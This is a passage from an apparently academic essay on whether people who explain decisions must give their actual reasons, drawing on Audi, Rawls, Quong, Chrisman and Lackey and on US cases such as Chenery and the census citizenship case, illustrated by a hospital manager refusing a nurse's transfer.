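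A judge could meet even this stricter requirement without revealing why she ruled as she did. She might dislike a litigant, rule against him for that reason, and publish what she honestly considers the best argument for her ruling. To object to her explanation, we need a requirement about motive rather than a higher standard of argument.

### Adding a requirement of motive

Audi's 1993 article *The Place of Religious Argument in a Free and Democratic Society* proposes such a requirement for political life. He thinks people who support laws restricting what others may do have two obligations, neither of them absolute. Under his principle of secular rationale, they should not support such a law unless they have, and are willing to offer, an adequate secular reason for it. Under his principle of secular motivation, they should also be sufficiently motivated by an adequate secular reason. He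 calls a reason secular if its force does not depend on the existence of God, theology or the authority of a religious leader or institution.

Audi presents these principles as ideals of citizenship. He does not want to take away anyone's right to base a vote on religious reasons, or to stop people from having religious motives. Someone can satisfy both principles while caring more about her religious reasons than her secular ones.

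Under his counterfactual test, a secular reason is a sufficient motive if the person would act on it even without her other reasons, with everything else staying the same. To apply the test to Ruth, we imagine that she didn't dislike Daniel but the staffing rule was still in place, and ask whether she would still have refused because of the rule. If so, the rule was a sufficient motive, however much she also enjoyed refusing him.

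Audi's test is stricter in one way than the own-reasons standard, which depends on what explainers take their reasons to be. He says in a footnote that believing a reason is motivationally sufficient does not make it so, although a justified mistake is some excuse. In another way, the test is more lenient. Suppose Ruth was so angry when she saw Daniel's name that she refused before thinking about the rule. On any other day she would have looked it up, found that it applied, and refused for that reason. She passes Audi's test because the rule would have moved her if she had not been so angry, even though it did not move her this time. The test is therefore better at showing whether a decision depended on a bad motive, which was Neblo's worry, than at identifying the explainer's own reason.

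Audi asks people to apply the test to themselves by listing their significant reasons, considering how much each one weighs with them, and imagining how they would act if some of them were absent. Critics reply that people often lack the insight to do this reliably, but Audi requires only a reasonable attempt and accepts that a conscientious person may get it wrong. He adds that opponents can help by asking awkward questions, and that if people turn out to be bad at identifying their reasons, they have all the more need to try. Research on self-knowledge gives him some support, since people can be fairly accurate about how they weighed considerations that somebody has listed for them. But people in that research were reporting on choices they had really made, while Audi's test requires them to predict how they would have chosen with different motives.

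The law professor Scott Altman, whose work Schwartzman discusses, even thinks that judges should avoid looking too closely at how they decide. He argues that believing legal rules determine their decisions makes judges more restrained, even if the belief is inaccurate. If he is right, a requirement of motive could make decisions worse by encouraging judges to discover how free they are. But this is only a prediction about judges, and a judge who protects her self-restraint by refusing to examine her motives has the same problem Ruth has when she avoids thinking about her resentment.

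### The waiting-period example

The more basic objection to the motivation principle is that motives have no direct bearing on whether a law is justified. Critics imagine a citizen who wants the law to require a 24-hour wait between a woman's request for a non-urgent late-term abortion and the procedure. The citizen offers secular reasons, such as a fetus's supposed right to a future and uncertainty about when a fetus becomes a person, and sincerely believes they are sufficient. But her motives are religious, and she would support the law even if the secular reasons together did not justify it.

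Suppose the secular reasons do justify the waiting period. It seems strange to say that this citizen should keep quiet because those reasons did not motivate her, when she supports a justified law and has offered good reasons for it. If another citizen made the same speech from secular motives, listeners would have just as much reason to agree with it.

As described, though, the example does not clearly violate Audi's principle. The citizen would support the law without adequate secular reasons, which shows that her religious reasons are enough to move her, and Audi allows that. His test is whether she would support it without her *religious* reasons. She might pass, because each set of reasons might be enough to move her on its own. Similarly, Ruth might have refused Daniel out of dislike even without the rule, and because of the rule even if she had liked him. To show a violation, the critics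 need to add that their citizen would not have supported the waiting period without her faith.

With that addition, the objection is strong. If a law is justified, a supporter's motives cannot make it unjustified. Audi has a possible reply in his account of coercion, on which a state may coerce someone for a certain reason only if, among other things, she would act for that reason or a closely related one if she were fully rational and informed. The reason *for which* the state coerces people therefore matters, and a hidden religious reason might be the wrong kind.

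However, the state's reason for a law is not the same as one voter's motive. Thousands of people may support the waiting period for many different reasons, and its official rationale may be entirely secular. Audi's reply works better when one person makes the decision. If Ruth alone decides whether Daniel can transfer, no one else's better motives can make up for hers.

### Whether the campaigner is insincere

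Defenders of the motivation principle also appeal to sincerity. They say it is manipulative to get people to do what we want by offering them reasons that do not move us. Audi gives the example of a group that wants a law requiring circumcision for religious reasons, but argues for it in public with statistics about cervical cancer that its members do not find convincing. He says such reasons would only cloak the group's religious motives.

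This example supports the belief standard at least as much as the motivation principle. The group is offering evidence it does not find convincing, which the belief standard already forbids. To show that motive matters too, the example would need members who do find the statistics convincing but would not have campaigned for the law without their faith. The charge of manipulation is then much weaker, because they are inviting others to accept an argument they accept themselves.

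Critics of the principle use this point to defend the citizen in the waiting-period example. They imagine that she believes her secular reasons are sufficient, openly admits that her motives are religious, and promises to find new secular arguments or stop campaigning if her opponents refute hers. She is plainly not insincere, and her case shows that people can offer reasons that did not move them without deceiving anybody.

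But she differs from the citizen in the original example in two ways. First, she admits her motives, so nobody can mistake the secular reasons for them, as when Ruth admits to a private reason. Her case therefore does not show that someone who keeps her motives quiet is equally sincere. Second, she promises to stop campaigning if she runs out of adequate secular reasons, whereas the original citizen would have supported the law without them. Her secular reasons may not have been why she started, but if she keeps her word, they help determine whether she continues.

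A manager could treat a rule in the same way. Suppose Ruth wanted to refuse Daniel out of dislike, but would have let him go if the rule had allowed it. The rule did not make her want to refuse, but she would not have acted on that wish without it. Calling the rule her only reason would be misleading, but it played a larger part than it would have if she had been determined to refuse him anyway. The belief standard treats both cases alike, as long as Ruth believes the rule is sufficient.

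Defenders of the motivation principle could make a weaker demand, that people admit when the reasons they offer did not motivate them. Critics reply that silence about motives does little damage to trust, since few people expect their fellow citizens to disclose their motives reliably. They also warn that the demand would tempt people with unacceptable motives to lie about them.

The first reply is persuasive about politics. If nobody takes a campaigner's arguments as a report of what moved her, she misleads no one by leaving her motives out. The second is weaker, because almost any duty to disclose something tempts people to lie about it, and we do not usually treat this as a decisive objection. A campaigner could also meet the demand without describing her motives, by saying that these arguments were not what convinced her.

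Critics add that even if the campaigner were insincere, this would reflect badly on her character but would not weaken her arguments. Like Golding's point about judges, this objection is about justification, so it cannot show that the belief standard is the right account of a sincere explanation.

An important difference between Ruth and the campaigner is what each has been asked. The campaigner is trying to show that a legislature should pass a law. Her listeners can judge her arguments without knowing why she took up the cause, so it is reasonable to require only that she believe them. Ruth has already decided, and Daniel has asked her why. Her belief that the rule is a sufficient reason makes her answer sincere only if he just wanted to know whether the hospital's rules allow the transfer.

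## Reasons openly offered as not one's own

Ruth could avoid misleading Daniel by being open about the reason she cites. In version 5 she is open about her motive, telling him that she had a private reason and that the rule forbids the transfer anyway. She could also be open about her beliefs. Suppose she thinks the rule does not cover Daniel, but knows he has always told colleagues that it covers everyone. She might say, "I don't think the rule covers you, but you do, so by your own reading you have to stay." This explanation would fail the belief standard, because she does not think the reason is sufficient, but it would not deceive him.

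### Arguing from other people's premises

Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, describes a respectable political version of this, which he calls reasoning from conjecture. The speaker argues from what he conjectures other people believe. For example, some believers think that their religion conflicts with a liberal constitution. Someone who does not share the religion can argue from its doctrines that these believers could endorse the constitution. He might say that toleration is a limit God sets on human liberty. He offers this as a ground that believers could consistently assert, without claiming that it is true.

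Rawls says conjecture must be "sincere and not manipulative". Speakers must openly explain their intentions and state that they do not assert the premises. They should aim to clear up a misunderstanding, which may be partly their own. "Sincere" here seems to mean being honest about how and why they are using the premises. It cannot mean believing the premises, since the speakers have said they do not assert them.

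Rawls defines public justification as argument from premises that the speaker accepts and thinks others could reasonably accept. Conjecture does not start from premises the speaker accepts, so Rawls does not count it as public reasoning. It may persuade a believer to endorse a political conception that then provides public reasons, but citizens still need those reasons to justify a law.

Schwartzman (2012), in *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture*, develops the idea of conjecture to answer the objection that Rawls's theory offers no way to decide conflicts between public and non-public reasons. If a woman's faith tells her to oppose a law that public reasons support, repeating the public reasons may not help. Conjecture allows someone who does not share her faith to argue from within it that she should give public reasons priority. Schwartzman defends the practice against the objections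 that it is insincere, that it is a form of cultural imperialism, and that outsiders lack the authority to say what a religion implies.

Disclosure answers the first objection better than the other two. A speaker who begins "I'm not a Muslim, but" has not pretended to be one. In Moran's terms, he vouches for the inference but not for the premises. He may still misread the Qur'an, and Muslims may still resent the lesson, but he has at least warned them that this is an outsider's interpretation, which they may want to check.

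This is consistent with Schwartzman's view that a judge owes the losing party a ground she believes is sufficient. Ruth gives Daniel no such ground if she tells him that the rule binds him only on his own reading. He will ask why *she* is refusing. An atheist who argues for toleration from religious premises can answer the equivalent question, because he presumably has his own reasons for supporting toleration. Ruth has only her dislike, so her honesty makes it obvious that she is using her power over Daniel without a reason she is willing to defend.

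### What a private reason still hides

Ruth does not have this problem in version 5, because she believes the rule is sufficient. Loriaux says in her introduction to Baiasu and Loriaux's *Sincerity in Politics and International Relations* (2017) that sincere people can keep secrets. But Loriaux also counts it as misleading to deliberately conceal part of a situation to gain some control over what others believe or do. Ruth has told Daniel that there is a private reason, but not what it is.

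Ruth's reason might be that another nurse on the ward is about to start cancer treatment and has asked her not to tell anyone, or that Daniel once complained about her. Daniel will probably assume it is something like the first, since people rarely describe a grudge as "a private reason". If Ruth chose the phrase so that he would assume this, she has misled him, even though she has admitted that the rule was not why she refused.

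Rawls's condition would require more of Ruth. His speakers must disown their premises and also explain their intentions, and she has done only something like the first. Rawls also says that people arguing about public support for church schools are likely to doubt one another's commitment to basic constitutional values. He therefore thinks it wise for all sides to introduce their religious or secular doctrines and explain how these support those values. Daniel may similarly doubt that Ruth cares about the staffing rule. Hearing about the sick colleague would reassure him, but the grudge would confirm his doubts.

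However, Rawls disagrees with critics who say we should always present what we think are the true grounds of our views. He argues that citizens with different doctrines need a shared basis for political argument, so they should address one another as citizens. This justifies leaving out what lies behind a reason. For example, a Catholic who argues from the value of human life may leave out the theology that makes her value it. But Ruth's grudge is a separate reason from the staffing rule, not the basis for it, and it is the one she acted on.

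She could keep that reason private and still tell Daniel what would change her mind. If she says, "Once the ward is fully staffed, I'll let you go," and means it, he knows what to expect. If she would refuse him even then, he needs to know that more than he needs to know about the grudge. If she admits only that she has a private reason, he learns that the rule was not her motive, but he still doesn't know whether getting round it would help him.

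### Whether a reason one rejects can justify a law

The philosopher Jonathan Quong argues that sincerity rules out justifying a law to people by reasons one thinks are unsound. Tyndal (2019), in *Public Reason, Non-Public Reasons, and the Accessibility Requirement*, sets out the principle on which Quong relies. If Andy wants Bea to support a law, he may endorse it only if he reasonably believes that

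- he is justified in endorsing it, and
- Bea is justified in endorsing it too.

He may also offer her only arguments that he reasonably believes she would be justified in accepting.

Enrico Zoffoli, in a chapter of Baiasu and Loriaux's book, explains how this principle affects conjecture. Andy supports a law for his own reason, but tells Bea that her religion gives her a different reason to support it. He thinks her religion is false and does not believe that it justifies the law, so it is unclear how he can sincerely tell her that it is a reason for her to accept the law. If he has no other argument to offer her, he can hardly believe that the law is justified to her. Zoffoli quotes Audi, who similarly asks why a reason should move others if it does not move the person offering it.

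The philosopher Gerald Gaus answers that people with different starting points can be justified in holding conflicting beliefs. Andy might think that Bea's religion is wrong, but that she is justified in believing it and so has a good reason to support the law. That differs from arguing from premises he thinks are crazy. Quong replies that many reasonable people do not see rival doctrines this way. If Andy is an atheist who thinks religion is an irrational illusion, he cannot honestly say that it justifies anything, even for Bea.

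Another answer is for Andy to disclose that the reason he offers Bea is not his own. "Your religion is a reason for you to accept this law" can mean that her religion justifies accepting it, or only that she would be inconsistent if she kept her religion and rejected the law. Andy can sincerely make the second claim whatever he thinks of her religion, just as an atheist can remind a Catholic friend that it is Good Friday before she orders a steak. But this inconsistency does not show that the law is justified to Bea, since she could also avoid it by giving up her religion. Quong's argument therefore succeeds against people who offer conjecture as a justification, but not against people who openly use it to point out an inconsistency. Rawls can accept this, because he does not treat conjecture as public justification.

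Zoffoli agrees that Quong's principle excludes arguments like Andy's, but thinks this counts against the principle. The principle concerns what people actually believe, and reasonable people can have badly supported beliefs. He argues that we cannot justify a law without some theory of when beliefs are justified, and that reasonable people disagree about those theories too. He concludes that sincerity may be a virtue in people who argue about politics but should not be a strict requirement.

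Tyndal objects to a different consequence of the principle. A woman who supports a law purely because of her faith, and openly says so, violates Quong's principle unless she thinks other people would be justified in accepting that reason. Tyndal does not see how she disrespects anyone. She is proposing a law, not demanding that others obey it, and public justification protects them because a law is not justified if some of them lack sufficient reason to accept it. Her argument may also be useful, because others who share her faith may realise they have a reason to support the law, or someone may show that the argument is a bad one.

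Quong's principle is thus very different from the own-reasons standard, because it concerns whether we believe we have justified something to others rather than whether we have told them what moved us. If Ruth admitted that she was punishing Daniel for his complaint, she would meet the own-reasons standard but violate Quong's principle.

Tyndal does keep a weaker sincerity requirement, to exclude manipulation. In his example, Ari tells Sky that her existing beliefs commit her to supporting a policy. He keeps pressing this argument even though he knows that her beliefs are poorly formed and that the policy does not follow from them. Ari could truthfully say "I don't share your beliefs" and still manipulate Sky by hiding that the policy does not follow. So people who argue from premises they reject should at least believe that their conclusion follows from those premises.

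Tyndal's defence of offering reasons that others cannot accept does not help Ruth much. He limits it to citizens who are not officials, and allows that officials may have different obligations. Ruth is more like an official, since she is deciding that Daniel must stay on the ward, not just proposing it. Daniel has to stay even if he finds her argument worthless, whereas Sky can reject Ari's argument and vote against the policy.

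### Honesty in place of sincerity

Carey (2018), in *Public Reason-Honesty, Not Sincerity*, argues for replacing the sincerity principle with a weaker principle of honesty. As Chrisman (2022) summarizes it in *Discursive Integrity and the Principles of Responsible Public Debate*, people who publicly justify the state's use of force should be honest about whether they believe the reasons they offer, but those reasons need not be their own reasons for thinking the force is justified. Suppose a government minister wants shops to close on Sundays so that shop workers share a day off. She could tell church leaders that their teaching supports the law, as long as she did not pretend to believe that teaching. Quong's principle would forbid this if she thought the teaching gave them no justification for the law.

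Chrisman considers honesty a more realistic requirement than sincerity. Tyndal also cites Carey's claim that allowing non-public reasons into public debate may increase participation and "yield more stable agreements". That is plausible in the example, because church leaders who support Sunday closing on religious grounds have a reason to keep supporting it after the minister leaves office. But they may feel used if she keeps quoting scripture she does not believe. Whether honesty makes agreements more stable is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies.

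How the principle applies to Ruth depends on what it requires her to be honest about. In version 2 she believes that the rule is sufficient but knows that dislike moved her. If she only has to be honest about her beliefs, she can cite the rule. She can also cite it if she has to be honest about why she thinks the refusal was justified, since the rule may really be what convinces her. Her dislike explains only why she refused, so the principle would cover her case only if it also required honesty about motives.

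An honesty principle extended in this way is stricter than the belief standard in some cases and more lenient in others.

| What Ruth does | Belief standard | Honesty about belief and motive |
|---|---|---|
| Cites the rule, which she thinks sufficient, and lets Daniel believe it moved her | passes | fails |
| Cites the rule, which she thinks sufficient, and says it was not why she refused | passes | passes |
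| Says the rule binds him on his reading but not on hers | fails | passes |
| Cites the rule as if she thought it applied, though she thinks it does not | fails | fails |

Another question is how much Ruth has to volunteer. Rawls requires speakers to *state* that they do not assert their premises, whereas a weaker principle might only forbid them to pretend. The difference hardly matters when Daniel asks Ruth "Why not?", because if she answers with the rule alone, she is already pretending that it moved her.

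### Answering for what one says

Chrisman thinks political debate needs something besides sincerity and honesty. He distinguishes expressive sincerity, which is saying what one really thinks, from discursive integrity, which is taking responsibility for what one says in a way that warrants relying on it. People with discursive integrity are prepared to back up their claims when others disagree and to modify those they cannot defend. Someone who answers every objection with "Well, it's just my opinion" may be sincere but lacks integrity in this sense. Chrisman also knows philosophers who will defend a claim endlessly and leave him unsure whether they believe it.

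The two ideals come from different views of language. One, which Chrisman traces to John Locke, is that we speak mainly to express what is already in our minds. The other, which he traces to Charles Sanders Peirce, is that we speak mainly to make commitments that others can hold us to. He suspects both are partly right, but gives three arguments for paying more attention to integrity in public debate.

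Chrisman's first argument is about democracy. Many theorists think majority decisions are legitimate only if they follow a genuine exchange of reasons, which gives the losing side grounds to accept the result. People who refuse to defend or reconsider their claims halt that exchange, so they do more damage than people who do not believe their claims. His examples of insincerity include a persistent devil's advocate and an official who justifies using force on grounds she does not believe but knows will convince the people affected. He says such insincerity can be annoying and sometimes wrong, but others can still examine the reasons and perhaps reach a better decision.

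The second is that people often do not know what they think about complicated questions. Many say that burning fossil fuels is causing dangerous climate change but live as if they did not believe it. There may be no clear fact about what they really believe, and so none about whether they are sincere. They can still defend or revise what they say. Chrisman grants that this too takes some self-awareness, including some idea of the reasons one's view is based on, so integrity only reduces the problem of self-knowledge.

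The third is about learning from what other people tell us. We can usually take a stranger's word for where the station is, but not for whether a tax is fair, since we can easily find or imagine someone who would say the opposite. On such questions, hearing that a person sincerely holds an opinion does not help us much, so we need to hear the reasons for it.

This third argument is about claims that people should not accept on trust. Daniel has to rely largely on Ruth's word for why she refused, so the argument gives no reason to care less about sincerity when she explains her refusal.

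Integrity requires Ruth to defend what she says about the rule, and to withdraw it if Daniel finds that the hospital has repealed the rule. She can do both whatever her own reason for refusing was. But she cannot honestly defend the claim that she refused because of the rule, so she would do better not to make it.

But what should happen to the refusal if Daniel wins the argument? Suppose he proves that the ward is fully staffed. Ruth concedes the point and cites continuity of care. He answers that, and she cites the training budget. She has defended each claim as well as she could and dropped those she could not defend, but he still has no transfer. In a footnote, Chrisman mentions a similar case from the philosopher Mark Lance, about a politician who is good at justifying and retracting his claims but does not act on them because he does not really believe them.

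Ruth arguably lacks integrity here, since Daniel cannot rely on reasons that she replaces whenever they fail. Someone who withdraws a bad reason for a decision should also reconsider the decision or say what it really rests on. While the rule forbids the transfer, Ruth may not need to reveal her private reason. Once Daniel shows that the rule does not apply, her private reason is the only one left, and she should either tell him what it is or let him transfer. If she cannot tell him without betraying a sick colleague's confidence, she could ask a more senior manager to judge whether the reason is good enough.

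### The teacher who does not believe the lesson

In the cases so far, disclosure has made it acceptable to use reasons that one does not believe. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes a case in which even disclosure seems unnecessary. A teacher believes in creationism on faith but recognises that the scientific evidence overwhelmingly supports evolution. She thinks her job is to teach what the evidence supports, so she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, although she does not believe it. Lackey calls this a selfless assertion.

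On Searle's orthodox view the teacher is insincere, since she asserts something she does not believe. But it is hard to blame her, because her pupils want to know what scientists have found out and she tells them accurately. They would learn less if she taught what she believed. The lesson is not about her own opinion, so she does not mislead them about anything they are asking. If a pupil asked, "Do *you* believe that, Miss?", she would have to say no or decline to answer.

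Lackey concludes that people need not believe what they assert, but it must be reasonable for them to believe it, and they must assert it at least partly *because* it is reasonable. Ruth could meet this condition when she tells Daniel that the rule forbids his transfer. Suppose the text clearly covers him and the personnel office has confirmed it, but she has a stubborn feeling, which she recognises as irrational, that the rule cannot apply to him. If she sets the feeling aside and tells him that it does, she is like the teacher. In version 3 she also disbelieves what she says, but she is not like the teacher, because she says it only because she expects Daniel to accept it. The externalist standard treats the two cases alike.

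The verdict on the teacher does not extend to the claim that Ruth refused because of the rule. The teacher disbelieves what she teaches, but she does not misrepresent why she teaches it. If the head teacher asked why evolution was in her lesson plan, the teacher could truthfully give the evidence for it as her own reason. She would be in Ruth's position if she gave that answer but taught evolution only because she feared losing her job. What she told the class would still be well supported, but she would have given the head teacher a false reason for teaching it.

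People can make something like a selfless assertion about their own motives, but it would be quite different from Ruth's excuse. Suppose she honestly thinks she refused Daniel because of the rule. A colleague then shows her that she has only ever held three nurses to it, Daniel and two others, all of whom had complained about her. She sees what the records suggest but cannot believe it. If she tells Daniel that she refused because he had complained, she fails the own-reasons standard, since she does not think this was her reason. Yet he would learn more from that answer than from the one she believes. She could tell him what the records show and add that it had not seemed that way to her, which would avoid asserting something she does not believe.

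## When the law accepts reasons other than the actual ones

When someone challenges a government decision in court, judges have to decide whether the government may defend it with a reason it did not act on. American courts generally allow this for statutes and forbid it for decisions by government agencies. Judges have had to apply these rules to real disputes and justify them, so the cases are a useful test of the standards discussed so far. But the rules also depend on what courts can find out and whom they have authority to overrule, so a rule that lets a government cite a reason does not settle whether citing it is honest.

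### Reasons a legislature might have had

American law comes closest to an externalist standard when courts review ordinary economic legislation. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the test in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993). Congress required cable television systems to get a franchise from local authorities, but exempted those that served only buildings under common ownership or management and used no public right-of-way. Some companies put a satellite dish on one building and ran cables to others nearby. They needed a franchise if the buildings had different owners and managers, but not if one landlord owned them all. The companies argued that this distinction was irrational and denied them equal protection of the law, and a court of appeals agreed.

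The Supreme Court reversed, holding that such a law is valid if there is "any reasonably conceivable state of facts that could provide a rational basis" for the distinction. Congress might have thought that systems limited to one owner's buildings would usually be small, so that regulating them would cost more than it achieved. Or it might have feared that an operator with a dish on one building could connect the neighbouring ones so cheaply that no competitor could follow. Nobody had to show that anyone in Congress had thought either of these things. Congress's actual motive was irrelevant, the Court said, because the Court never requires a legislature to state its reasons.

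This test is even more lenient than the externalist standard, because a law can pass it based on a false belief that Congress could sensibly have held. Government lawyers can usually think of a suitable justification, and challengers rarely win. The practical argument against externalist standards, that almost anyone can meet them, applies quite well to this part of the law.

However, *Beach* does not permit anyone to misrepresent a motive. A judge who writes that Congress "might have thought" something is openly guessing. The case supports Golding's view that a decision can be justified whatever its makers were thinking, but it doesn't address how a senator should answer if a cable company asks why he voted for the exemption.

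Eidelson (2021), in *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court*, recalls the legal scholar Gerald Gunther's proposal that courts press states to explain their laws. The proposal failed for two reasons. The first was that legislators have different aims, which are difficult to combine into one. Some members of Congress, for example, might have voted for the cable exemption to save money and others to please landlords, and many may never have read it. The second was that the Supreme Court felt it had no authority to make a legislature explain itself.

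### Justifications that must be genuine

Neither difficulty stopped the Court from requiring a state's actual reasons in *United States v. Virginia* (1996). The Virginia Military Institute, a state college, admitted only men. Virginia said that a men's college made its higher education more varied, and that admitting women would ruin the institute's harsh training. The Court ruled against the state by seven votes to one, holding that a government that treats men and women differently must offer a justification that is "genuine, not hypothesized or invented post hoc in response to litigation".

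The evidence against the first reason was historical. When Virginia founded the institute in 1839, it offered women no public higher education, so it can hardly have excluded them for the sake of variety. The Court also found no persuasive evidence that the state later adopted such a policy. Because the reason did not fit what the state had done, the justices could reject it without knowing what any legislator had thought.

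Virginia's officials may well have believed the argument about training, but the Court still rejected it for relying on overbroad generalizations about what women can do. So a justification for treating the sexes differently has to be sound as well as genuine.

Virginia's case differs from *Beach* in the risk that prejudice produced the decision. A merely conceivable reason does little to rule out prejudice, and this matters more for the exclusion of women than for cable franchises, because governments have often given respectable reasons for excluding women that concealed prejudice. The cases don't differ in the number of motives involved, since Virginia's legislature was also full of people with different aims.

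### Grounds an agency gave when it acted

Courts treat agencies more strictly. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred stock while the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, was considering plans to reorganize the company. The Commission approved a plan that let other holders of preferred stock convert it into shares of the new company but required the managers to give up theirs for what they had paid. It based this requirement on principles that courts had developed about managers' duties to investors, without finding that these managers had cheated anyone.

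The Supreme Court decided that those principles did not support the order. The Commission's lawyers offered a different defence, that its experience of such reorganizations justified the order under the statute. The Court refused to uphold the order on that basis, because it had to judge the order on the grounds that the record showed the Commission had acted on. It did not matter that the Commission *might* have made findings that would justify the result.

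The Commission then reconsidered and again refused to let the managers convert their stock, this time relying on its own experience and its reading of the statute. The case returned to the Supreme Court, which sided with the Commission in 1947. The managers were no better off after four years' delay, but the Commission had now made the judgment that its lawyers had previously tried to make for it.

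*Chenery* would stop the hospital from defending Ruth's refusal by citing continuity of care after Daniel had shown that the ward was fully staffed. She would have to decide again, though she could still refuse. The rule would not address her dislike of him, because she cited the staffing rule from the start. *Chenery* holds decision-makers to the reasons they gave at the time, which may not be the reasons that moved them, or even reasons they believed.

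Courts generally may uphold a federal agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave, a rule that *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (Stack, 2007) points out is unusual. The Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds that Congress did not state, and an appeals court may affirm a lower court's judgment even if the lower court gave the wrong reasons. The difficulty of combining many people's aims cannot fully explain why courts accept these other grounds, because the lower court's decision may have come from a single trial judge.

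Discretion explains more of the difference between how courts review trial judges and agencies. Appeals judges can work out for themselves what the law requires, so they can uphold a trial judge's correct decision on their own reasoning. But when Congress has left a choice of policy to an agency, a court has no authority to make that choice. If judges upheld an agency's order on a policy the agency had never adopted, they would be choosing the policy themselves. The Supreme Court gave essentially this argument in *Chenery*.

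### The census question

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Court dealt with an agency that gave a false reason from the start, which *Chenery* does not cover. Wilbur Ross, the Commerce Secretary, had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department had asked for the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which prohibits racial discrimination in voting. He repeated this to three congressional committees and said he was responding "solely" to the request.

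Documents that emerged in the lawsuit contradicted Ross. LexisNexis' *Ross' Rationale for Census Citizenship Question 'Contrived'* (2019) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote that the Commerce Department had gone "to great lengths" to elicit the request from the Justice Department or any other willing agency. Roberts concluded that the voting-rights rationale, the only one Ross had given, "seems to have been contrived".

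Roberts wrote for two different majorities. With the more conservative justices, he held that Ross's explanation would have been adequate if it had been true. With the more liberal ones, he held that the department could not rely on it because it was not the real explanation, and the Court sent the case back to the department. Ross's decision therefore failed even though his stated reason met something like an externalist standard. He could in principle have tried again with another reason, but the deadline for printing the forms was close, and the administration dropped the question two weeks later.

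The Court never established Ross's actual reason. According to WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*, government experts predicted that the question would leave about 6.5 million people uncounted, which could have reduced Democratic representation. But the Court did not have to find that Ross wanted that result. It could tell that his stated reason was false without knowing the true one, just as Daniel could learn from the records of past transfers that the staffing rule was not Ruth's reason and still not know about the grudge.

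Roberts said that agencies must offer "genuine justifications" that courts and "the interested public" can scrutinize, and that accepting contrived ones would defeat the purpose. Eidelson thinks the reference to the public explains the result. If an agency's explanation were only evidence of how it had reasoned, a court that discovered a false one would keep looking for the real reason, and would uphold the decision if that reason was good enough. Roberts treated the false explanation as a sufficient defect. That is easier to defend if the agency also owed the public an explanation, because Ross had already misled the public by the time the truth came out.

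### What accountability requires

Eidelson's argument starts with an elderly relative who asks someone to visit her in a nursing home. He declines, which is conscientious if he is afraid of giving her an infection but callous if he just wants to watch television. Someone who knows only that he stayed at home cannot tell whether to blame him or what to expect of him next time. Eidelson thinks voters face the same problem when they judge governments, since the same policy can express compassion or cruelty depending on the reasons for it.

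Eidelson returns to the example to work out how much honesty the census ruling requires. Roberts had said that agencies need not disclose every reason, and the dissenting justices took his rule to cover only cases in which the stated reason played no part. Suppose that the relative's visitor really was infectious and that this influenced him a little, but that he would have gone if the cable had been out. If he says he stayed away because of the infection, he misleads people even though it was one of his reasons. Eidelson concludes that the agency must both have acted on the stated reason and have considered it sufficient without the others.

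| Part the stated reason played in the decision | Dissenters' reading of the rule | Eidelson's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | fails | fails |
| Some, but not enough without unstated reasons | passes | fails |
| Enough on its own, though unstated reasons also counted | passes | passes |
| Enough on its own, but the agency added an invented reason | passes | may fail |

The second row shows a gap in the own-reasons standard. Suppose the staffing rule inclined Ruth slightly towards refusing, but she would have found a way round it for any other nurse. Citing the rule meets the standard, because she believes it moved her, but Daniel is misled as badly as if it had played no part. A defender could close the gap by requiring the explainer to cite a reason that she believes was enough to move her. The last row describes the kind of padding that Schwartzman's amended principle forbids judges to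 use. Eidelson worries that the invented reason might distract the public from the real one.

He finds the same concern in a 2020 case, *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California*. The Trump administration had ended DACA, a programme that protected from deportation many people brought to the United States as children. It said the programme was illegal and that only Congress could save it. When told that 86 per cent of Americans supported relief for these people, Trump replied that he had no right to grant it without Congress. Nine months after the original decision, a new Secretary of Homeland Security added that she would end DACA as a matter of policy even if it were legal.

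The Court refused to consider this later reason, as *Chenery* suggests it should. It also found that the department had more choice than it had admitted. Eidelson, who was co-counsel for some of the challengers, doubts that officials would have acted differently if they had understood their powers. On his reading, their more important fault was avoiding responsibility for an unpopular choice by presenting it as a legal necessity.

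By telling Daniel "The staffing rule forbids it," Ruth similarly invites him to blame the rule instead of her. Her answer would be false if the rule let managers make exceptions. Even if the rule leaves her no choice and the answer is true, it conceals that she would have refused him if she had been free to decide. Neither the externalist standard nor the belief standard accounts for this concealment.

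### Objections to looking for the real reason

Justice Samuel Alito wrote that federal judges had no authority to ask whether Ross's stated reasons were "his only reasons or his real reasons", WRAL reported. Justice Clarence Thomas complained that such an inquiry had no basis in the Administrative Procedure Act, which tells courts to set aside "arbitrary" or "capricious" decisions. A decision supported by a good reason is not obviously arbitrary just because an official lied about why he made it.

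Eidelson concedes that the rule against pretexts has no apparent basis in the Act's text, at least where no statute requires the agency to give reasons, but he replies that courts have developed many accepted rules of administrative law with only a loose connection to the Act. This may satisfy lawyers who are comfortable with judge-made rules, but Alito's objection is also about who should hold officials to account. If that is the job of voters and Congress, it may seem odd for unelected judges to do it. Eidelson answers that judges leave the policy to the officials and require only that the public get a fair chance to respond to it.

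Ballotpedia's *Department of Commerce v. New York* reports that the dissenters also feared the ruling would give opponents of any policy a new way to challenge it. This problem is hard to avoid because challengers usually need internal documents to prove a pretext. If courts seldom order agencies to produce them, officials can lie with little risk, but if courts do so often, almost any decision could lead to a search through officials' emails. Eidelson thinks the rule has some value even when discovery is rare, because officials still run some risk when they lie to a court.

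Some lawyers may doubt that accountability to the public explains these decisions at all. Krent (2022), replying to Eidelson in *The Roberts Court's Review of Administrative Action*, asks in the subtitle whether the Court is promoting political accountability or intensifying its review of process. Honesty would also matter under the second possibility, because a court cannot check how an agency reasoned if the agency describes reasoning that never took place. But the agency would then owe the truth mainly to the judges, and a lie that no longer obstructed their review would matter less.

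Eidelson raises the objection that most people ignore what agencies say, and he accepts that the vast majority of agency decisions attract very little public interest. His argument is therefore strongest for prominent decisions such as the census question, and it cannot support a general duty to reveal one's actual reasons. He also considers the charge that this kind of review whitewashes bad motives. A court can send a decision back for a more honest explanation without saying that prejudice motivated it, and the agency may return with a more careful story.

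### Whether giving reasons changes decisions

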